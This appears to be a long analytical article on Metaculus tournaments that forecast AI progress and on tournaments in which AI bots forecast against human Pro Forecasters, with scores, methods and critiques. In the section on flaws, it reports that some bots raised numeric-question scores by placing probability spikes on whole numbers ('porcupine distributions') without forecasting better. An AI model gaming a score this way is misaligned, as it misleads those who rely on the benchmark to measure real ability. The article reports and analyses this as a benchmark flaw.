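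The $50,000 was divided among five prizes: one for each of three rounds of about 30 questions, one for the best forecasters over all three rounds, and one for essays. To win a forecasting prize, participants had to answer every question, including long-range ones that would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes and so couldn't affect their tournament score. Metaculus wanted a complete set of answers to compare accuracy at different ranges, and it thought the long-range questions might be the most important. But a participant who only wanted the money could enter anything on them and spend her time on the others.

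The questions covered computer hardware, AI benchmarks, research activity and the economy. For example, forecasters predicted technology companies' market values and the number of new papers in particular branches of machine learning.

Prieto (2023) checked the tournament's results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy's website, though he stressed that the conclusions were his own. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. He used the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed, so his results don't apply directly to the community prediction.

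The tournament forecasts were only a little better than chance. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the range scores 0, and about 70% of the tournament forecasts beat that. The prize money evidently wasn't enough to produce good forecasts, though the questions may also have been harder than usual.

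An earlier set of AI questions, which Metaculus ran on a separate part of the site in 2019 and 2020, had gone better. Top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on its resolved continuous questions. There were only 11 of those, and they were different from the later questions, so this is weak evidence for choosing the forecasters instead of letting anyone take part.

Prieto also tested whether forecasters had expected AI to progress too quickly or too slowly. For each question, he found how much probability the forecast had placed below the actual result. If the result was exactly the median, the answer is 50%. Over many questions, an unbiased set of forecasts should produce answers spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A cluster near 0% means that forecasters expected too much, and a cluster near 100% means that they expected too little. (He reversed the scale for measures where a lower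 number means better AI.)

Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, but by little enough that it could be chance. The overall result alone would suggest that forecasters had judged the pace of AI about right, while a tournament with only benchmark questions would have made them look too cautious.

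Some of the measures were also only loosely connected to AI. Prieto pointed out that the supercomputers in one ranking mostly run scientific simulations, and that some of the fastest don't have the graphics chips that AI developers use. Over six months, the number of papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. So forecasters could be wrong about these numbers and still understand AI well.

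When the forecasts were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. Results were more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median, where calibrated forecasts would put four times as many. Accuracy didn't depend on how far ahead people were forecasting or on how many people answered, but every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and adding more people helps little once there are 25.

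Later results support the finding that forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, at least for a while. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the result AI achieved on the MATH mathematics benchmark and 7.2% to its result on MMLU. They gave only 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But forecasters in an Epoch AI study expected too much progress in 2025, so these errors don't justify adding a fixed correction to the next forecast.

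*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) calls the tournament a "bounded success" and suggests that Manifold might run a better one. It also recommends a resolution council for questions that would otherwise have no source to settle them. That would have let the tournament include questions about more than papers and share prices.

### The essay contest

The tournament's essay prize became a separate contest. Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest* asked writers to draw out the implications of the site's existing forecasts. It received over 20 entries, and *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* describes the five winning essays, written by four people.

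One winner, AABoyles, looked at what had surprised Metaculus forecasters since 2016. AI mastered the video game StarCraft and learned to write code sooner than they expected. They had anticipated its success at poker and protein folding. Progress on Winograd puzzles may have been slower than they expected.

Marius Hobbhahn found a contradiction in Metaculus forecasts of AI takeoff, which is how quickly the world would change once transformative AI existed. Forecasters predicted a fast takeoff when asked directly about transformative AI, but a slow one when asked about the economy or science in general. Hobbhahn wasn't sure whether they were uncertain or just inconsistent.

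Ege Erdil won twice. In one essay, he modelled the effects of widely deployed advanced AI and estimated that it would radically transform the economy in about three months. In the other, he used the history of economic growth to estimate when growth might speed up. His median estimate was that the economy would double about ten more times first, so anyone expecting the change within 20 years needed strong additional evidence, and he didn't think AI had provided enough. The two estimates are compatible because the three months would start only after advanced AI was widely deployed.

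The fourth winner, steven0461, assumed that transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2050 and estimated the probability of possible reasons. The most likely were that it needed much more computing power than expected (21%), that governments or others had coordinated to delay it (16%), or that a catastrophe had come first (14%). These essays give reasons why forecasters might be wrong, which the tournament's numerical forecasts don't include.

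### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus launched its largest recent AI project for human forecasters on April 20, 2026, with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. A tournament collects the forecasts, and a public website called the Hub presents them to policymakers, teachers and employers. Turan described the project as a faster alternative to federal employment projections, which come out every two years.

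More than 30 people from universities, charities, research groups and public agencies advised Metaculus. Metaculus chose occupations that employ many people, that the press often discusses, or that researchers consider especially exposed or unexposed to AI. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the occupation questions will resolve using the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual employment figures. If the bureau changes its job categories, administrators will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories. Five Pros forecast alongside the volunteers and must explain their reasoning.

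Turan divided the $35,000 in prizes into $5,000 for comments posted before September 2026, $10,000 for questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 for questions that close later. The winners of the $20,000 won't be paid until 2036. The comment prize rewards good reasoning whether or not it leads to the right answer, so Metaculus could judge it within the year.

The forecasts became milder after the launch. The first figures below are from Turan, and the later ones are from a statistics page by Metaculus:

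| Forecast for 2035 | At launch | December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in US employment since 2025 | About −3% | −2.2% |
| The same for the three most vulnerable occupations | −17.2% | −9.6% |
| Average hours worked per week | 34 | 36.5 |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 10.5% |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Fortune 500 companies with under 5,000 employees | 72 | 56 |
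| Workers' share of national income | 55.6% | 55.7% |

The three vulnerable occupations are software developers, financial specialists and people who sell services. Some forecasters may have changed their minds, or newcomers may have had milder views. The employment question for 2035 has only 61 forecasters, so a few recent forecasts could account for much of the change.

Turan pointed out the gap between Metaculus and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects growth of about 3% over the decade. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast runs from −11.3% to +4.5%, which includes the Bureau's figure, so forecasters consider that figure quite plausible. They also see a one-in-four chance of a fall of more than 11%, which would matter far more to a government than the difference between −2% and +3%. The Hub's main page shows only the medians, and the ranges are on the statistics page.

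The Pros disagree with each other too. Ľuboš Saloky expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, because AI saves labour and mainly benefits the owners of capital. Patrick Molgaard thinks the change could be slower than the technology allows. He points to workers who processed photographic film, whose numbers took five years to halve after 2010 even though their work was already practically obsolete.

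Forecasters sometimes disagree with research that ranks jobs by how much of the work AI could do. Teachers rank high in that research, but forecasters expect their employment to fall only 3% by 2035, since parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Forecasters also expect robots to take some warehouse work, which ranks low because it is physical. On the Metaculus question *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, users note that the robots aren't ready yet but that companies may be able to rent them cheaply.

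To estimate how much of the expected decline is due to AI, Metaculus asked a separate question that assumes AI stops improving on benchmarks. The median forecast for 2035 was +0.7% with that assumption and −2.2% without it. This suggests that further progress in AI accounts for about three of the five percentage points between Metaculus's forecast and the official projection. The comparison is rough because 48 people answered one question and 61 the other. Metaculus plans to repeat it with only the Pros, so that the same people answer both.

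Forecasters can't yet learn much from the results, because even the first employment questions are about 2027. Until then, readers have to judge the Hub by its arguments and by Metaculus's record on other subjects. Metaculus acknowledges that these questions run longer than its average question.

### The yearly contest with Astral Codex Ten

Metaculus runs a yearly contest with Astral Codex Ten that mixes AI questions with ones about politics, economics and culture. The prize pool rose from $2,500 in 2024 to $10,000 in 2025. According to Metaculus' *Leaderboards* page, Scott Alexander curated the 2025 questions. Readers supplied the questions for 2026, and Metaculus paid ten of the writers a total of $3,000. According to Astral Codex Ten, only forecasts standing on January 17 counted, so people could win without returning to the site all year.

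Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* lists Wildeford as the 2025 winner out of 2,975 participants and says the leading entrants each received about $100. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports a Brier score of 0.17 for the community prediction on the 32 yes-or-no questions that resolved. That is much better than chance, but most of those questions weren't about AI.

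One of them was whether a rationalist, an effective altruist or an AI safety researcher would appear on Joe Rogan's podcast before 2026. The retrospective's author did badly on it because he had underestimated how many guests Rogan has and hadn't considered how common "AI safety researcher" was becoming as a job title. A question that mentions AI can thus mostly test knowledge of other things.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten complained that the 2026 questions were too American and that many were already on prediction markets. One also found the previous year's forecasts dull, because the chance of an event happening before December falls towards zero as the months pass without it. A contest that takes forecasts in January does not reward people for following that decline.

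### What partners did with the forecasts

The best evidence of use comes from public health. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first included combined probability estimates in its published respiratory season outlook for 2024–25. Virginia health officials used Metaculus forecasts in planning sessions and shared them with local departments and the governor's office, according to *Christian's Shortform*, a series of posts with news from Metaculus. The forecasts reached decision-makers in both cases, but neither case shows that they changed a decision.

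There is less public evidence that forecasts about AI have influenced decisions. Open Philanthropy got a dataset and a useful check on forecasters' accuracy, but it hasn't named a grant that it made or refused because of the tournament. The Future of Life Institute workshop was meant to help US policymakers. According to its report, which expressed hope that later workshops would be more directly useful, it made "some meaningful progress". Writers and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Vitalik Buterin have cited Metaculus, and in May 2026 Frazier and Turan (2026) discussed the Hub's findings on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about law and AI. Citations and interviews spread forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts changed job training or tax law.

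This gives some support to the critic who wanted effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. The case isn't settled, because organisations seldom publish the reasons for their decisions, and a forecast can be useful even if it only confirms a plan. The Hub has also been public for less than a year. A fairer test would be for partners to write down in advance what they would do at different probabilities. If an education department would run the same courses whether graduate unemployment were 6% or 12%, it doesn't need the forecast. Funders seem to take the problem seriously, since Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* made it one of the themes of an essay prize.

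### Choosing the questions

A sponsor can give a misleading picture of AI by choosing which questions to ask, even without influencing the forecasts. In its Ragnarök series, for example, Metaculus forecast a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of people. Its separate forecast of human extinction five years after AGI was 1%. Both forecasts can be reasonable, but an AI safety campaigner and a technology company would probably quote different ones.

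The employment forecasts differ even more. The Hub's forecasters think US employment will probably fall by about 2% by 2035. The median forecast in Five Years After AGI is that 39.7% of the population will be in work, down by about a third from about 60% in the mid-2020s. Metaculus gives even odds of general AI by November 2030. If the series uses a similar definition, and lost jobs don't come back, there should be at least a one-in-four chance of a fall that large by late 2035. The Hub's forecasters give a one-in-four chance of a fall of 11% or more.

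The forecasts came from different people, and many on the Hub may not expect AGI by 2030. But the Hub could still have shown its sponsors both outlooks together. Its 93 questions include forecasts of employment if the economy keeps growing and if AI stops improving, but the December statistics include no matching forecast if AGI arrives.

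## Tournaments in which AI systems are the forecasters

Metaculus has run tournaments for AI systems since 2024. They are now part of FutureEval, the programme Metaculus introduced under that name in February 2026 to measure how well AI systems forecast. The entrants are bots, programs that fetch a question, ask one or more AI models about it and submit a forecast.

The questions are about events that haven't happened yet. Researchers could get results much faster by using old questions, but the answers may be in a model's training data or turn up in its web searches. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason to distrust several claims that AI has matched the best human forecasters. In one case, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, while the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). But the researchers had adjusted the system's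 probabilities, but not the crowd's, to improve calibration. Without the adjustment, the system scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's score.

### The parts of FutureEval

One part is a leaderboard of AI models. Metaculus runs a simple bot for each major model and gives them all the same prompt of about 30 lines, so differences in score come mostly from the models. Each bot searches for news, forecasts five times and submits a combination of the five. The prompt instructs the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Metaculus counts only the forecasts from a model's first year on the site, since models tend to get worse at forecasting as their training data ages.

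In May 2026, the best model on this leaderboard was about 16 points behind the Pro Forecasters. If progress continued along its past linear trend, the best model would match them around June 2027.

The main tournament is for bots built by outside developers. It runs three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions. According to Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, no human may step in while a bot is forecasting, the bot must post its reasoning with each forecast, and its maker must let Metaculus inspect the code.

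MiniBench is a smaller tournament that restarts every two weeks, with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Software writes and resolves the questions. Metaculus expects the results to be somewhat noisier, but developers can find out within weeks whether a change to their bot works.

FutureEval also has two human baselines. One is the community prediction, which is available for the questions that come from the main site. The other is the forecasts of Pro Forecasters, who answer about 100 questions in most seasons.

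The prizes total about $175,000 a year. In its announcement of the summer tournament, Metaculus (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for donating credits that let developers use their models for free, and AskNews, a news search service, for similar help. It doesn't name a sponsor for the prizes. Open Philanthropy has paid for comparisons of this kind.

AI companies help pay for a ranking of their own products by giving developers free credits. They can't change the scores, but the credits can influence which models developers use. In the second quarter of 2025, most developers avoided OpenAI's o3 because it was expensive, and Metaculus came second in its own tournament with a simple bot that used o3.

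### The spring 2026 tournament

The most detailed account of a season is *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), by Ben Wilson of Metaculus. It covers the tournament that ran from January 7 to April 15, which had 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. Questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus scored 297 questions, using each bot's forecast at closing time.

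Ten Pros also answered 99 of the 297 questions, a subset that Metaculus picked mostly at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

To compare the Pros with the bots, Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. It combines each team's forecasts as it does for the community prediction, but without giving newer ones more weight. It chooses the ten bots by their scores on questions other than the 99 shared ones. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would select some that had merely been lucky on those questions, and the luck would count in the team's favour. Two members of the spring team, laertes and nostreambot, weren't among the top ten in the tournament as a whole.

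For an event that happens, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Suppose the bots forecast a 60% chance of an event and the Pros forecast 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or −15. If it doesn't, the formula uses their probabilities for No, 40% and 30%, and the bots score +29. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

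### Six seasons of bots against Pros

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to +6 |

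(The last interval is a calculation from the p-value that Wilson reports. The autumn 2025 tournament has no score against Pros.)

On yes-or-no questions, the bots would average −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 57% probability when the Pros gave it 70%. They would average −1.25 if they gave it 69% instead.

The bots were probably improving in early 2025, even though they seemed to fall further behind the Pros. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus then added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which were harder for the bots. The Pros also said they had learned to work better as a team. Metaculus kept one bot on the same model, GPT-4o, through all four seasons, and it fell from 4th of 55 in the first to 82nd of 96 in the last as stronger bots joined.

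The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time, which is not the probability that they are equally good. The interval includes leads of up to about 6 points for either side. But it excludes a gap like the one in the second quarter of 2025, and so does the spring interval. The bots are clearly much closer to the Pros than they were then, but nobody can yet say whether they are equally good.

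If scores keep varying as much as they did in the spring, a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 840 questions to reach twice its standard error. At 99 questions a season, that is more than eight seasons, so a few more may not be enough to detect a gap of that size.

The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the average was nearly even because many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.5 on numeric ones. The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

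Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots individually, Pros took all of the top ten places in the second quarter of 2025, nine in spring 2026 and six in summer 2026, when four Pros beat every bot.

### What distinguished the good bots

In the early seasons, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus's own simple bots kept finishing near the top, and one won in the first quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the best of them came 18th, because developers had got better at scaffolding, the software that guides a model through research and forecasting. In autumn 2025 the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding helps about as much as nine months of model progress.

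GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, has scaffolding that, according to its maker, runs several kinds of news and web search at once, takes screenshots of the pages that will be used to resolve the question, checks the bot's forecasts against the site's rules, and combines several runs.

Models also seem to forecast better when they reason for longer. In the spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard setting and one that allowed more reasoning. All eight scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1's average score, for example, rose from 4.6 to 11.3. All the pairs answered the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be.

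Metaculus also asks developers how they built their bots. Of the ten best outside bots in the spring survey, nine used GPT-5.4 for their final forecasts. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* reports a correlation of 0.42 between using that model and a bot's average score (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Searching similar questions or markets, collecting text directly from web pages, and spending more hours on development each have a correlation of a little over 0.3 with the score. None of these correlations is statistically significant after Metaculus corrects for testing 33 features, since one or two would look significant by chance.

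The correction seems wise, because some of the autumn's best advice had little relationship with success in the spring:

| Practice | Correlation, autumn 2025 | Correlation, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping very high and very low forecasts | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| Calculating historical base rates | 0.38 | 0.02 |

(The autumn figures for capping and base rates cover only prize winners.)

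Simple reliability can matter as much as any of this. Nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a confusion over units, and about 150 more by missing ten questions. Several developers reported that their bots had mistaken open questions for resolved ones and made nearly certain forecasts. Avoiding such errors doesn't require a company's resources, and hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring.

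### Flaws in the comparison

Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 spring questions, about 9%, which is close to its historical rate. Only one of the 30 was among the 100 questions it gave the Pros, so the annulments hardly affected the comparison between the teams. But they removed about an eighth of the questions that Metaculus used to choose the bot team.

Some bots raised their scores on numeric questions without forecasting better. One question, about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, had a range of 0 to 150. The answer had to be a whole number, but Metaculus treated the range as continuous. Since the score depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the correct answer, a bot could score higher by putting spikes on the whole numbers and almost nothing between them. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution". The site usually divides a range into 200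 slices. On this question, about a quarter of the slices would contain no whole number, and moving their probability to the others would add about 14 points to a baseline score. People draw their curves with sliders and can't easily do the same.

When Metaculus discovers the problem, it converts the question to the discrete type, which removes the advantage. Metaculus may have missed some of these questions, and the bots led only on numeric questions in the spring.

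The site also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range. Bots therefore avoid the penalty for their worst forecasts, though the sliders keep people from making the same mistake.

Timing could favour either team. The Pros had three days to forecast and the bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period, so a Pro who finished on the first day and didn't return could miss news that the bots saw. But the Pros had much longer to think, and could correct each other's mistakes. They could also use AI tools in their research, so FutureEval doesn't compare AI with people working without AI.

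The questions' short time horizons are a more serious limit for anyone interested in the date of AGI. All the spring questions were due to resolve by the end of May. A bot can do well on them by finding the latest figures and knowing how rarely things change in a few weeks, which is useful but different from judging what AI will be like in 2040.

### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the site's most popular tournament for people, with about fifty questions a season. Bots can enter but can't win prizes.

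People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. One of Metaculus's simple bots, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but most of them answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, which put it in the lower half.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win a Cup before 2030. By August 20, a bot was leading. de Neufville reproduced the top five:

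| Place | Forecaster | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | Person | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 588 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533 |

Luck strongly affects rankings in a contest with fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares the final spring standings with the summer standings as of July. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Another leading spring bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had fallen to 40th.

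The Cup also rewards different things than FutureEval does. Its questions stay open for longer, so bots benefit from never forgetting to update their forecasts, and both bots and people can see the community prediction once Metaculus reveals it. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls the Cup standings "exhibition results" and doesn't think they prove that bots forecast as well as the best people.

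### Do AI forecasters make the crowd unnecessary?

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) thinks AI forecasters solve most of the problems with older ways of getting a forecast. He points out that a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small selection of questions of general interest, while anyone can ask an AI forecaster about anything.

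He had tried this himself by asking whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch took five minutes, charged $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's AI forecaster gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

This would help Metaculus most on neglected questions, such as the one about Montezuma's Revenge. A bot could update its forecast every morning.

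But Alexander's example also shows that someone still has to write a clear question. Metaculus's staff write or select the questions for the main bot tournament, and people settle disputes about what happened. People may not be needed for this work much longer, since MiniBench already automates both jobs and Bosse and colleagues had some success with AI-written questions. Decisions such as what counts as an "AI-created song" will probably be harder to automate, because people have to accept the answer.

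Bots may also depend on the human forecasters they would replace. Bots that checked similar questions or markets did somewhat better in the spring, though the difference could be chance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says nobody has examined whether the top AI systems on another test, ForecastBench, make independent forecasts or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. If people stopped forecasting, bots that copy them would get worse. If nearly all the best bots use the same model, they may also share its mistakes.

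The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the scores as 68.8 for the best specialised systems and 68.9 for the typical superforecaster. Always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100, so both scores are closer to 50 than to 100. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

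Harford worries mainly about what people would lose by leaving forecasting to machines. He compares it to having an AI write an essay, which may be excellent but teaches the person who asked for it nothing. Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. Aguirre valued the work of framing questions more than the probabilities, and a policymaker who gets a number from a bot can skip that work. But de Neufville argues that a single probability was never much use to decision makers, and that AI can also explain its reasons and explore many alternatives, which would be too slow and expensive with human forecasters.

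AI forecasters are less proven on the kinds of question that matter most for AI policy. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a law would change the chance of an accident. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real law.

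According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it then did. When Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, they put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. He rejected their answers because he thought such an unusual question was outside what they had proved good at, though he admitted that it looked bad to do so the first time they challenged his views.

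Finding out who is right about such questions will take a long time. The oldest forecasts in the bot tournaments date from 2024, so nobody can score a ten-year forecast from them before 2034. The human crowd has much the same problem.
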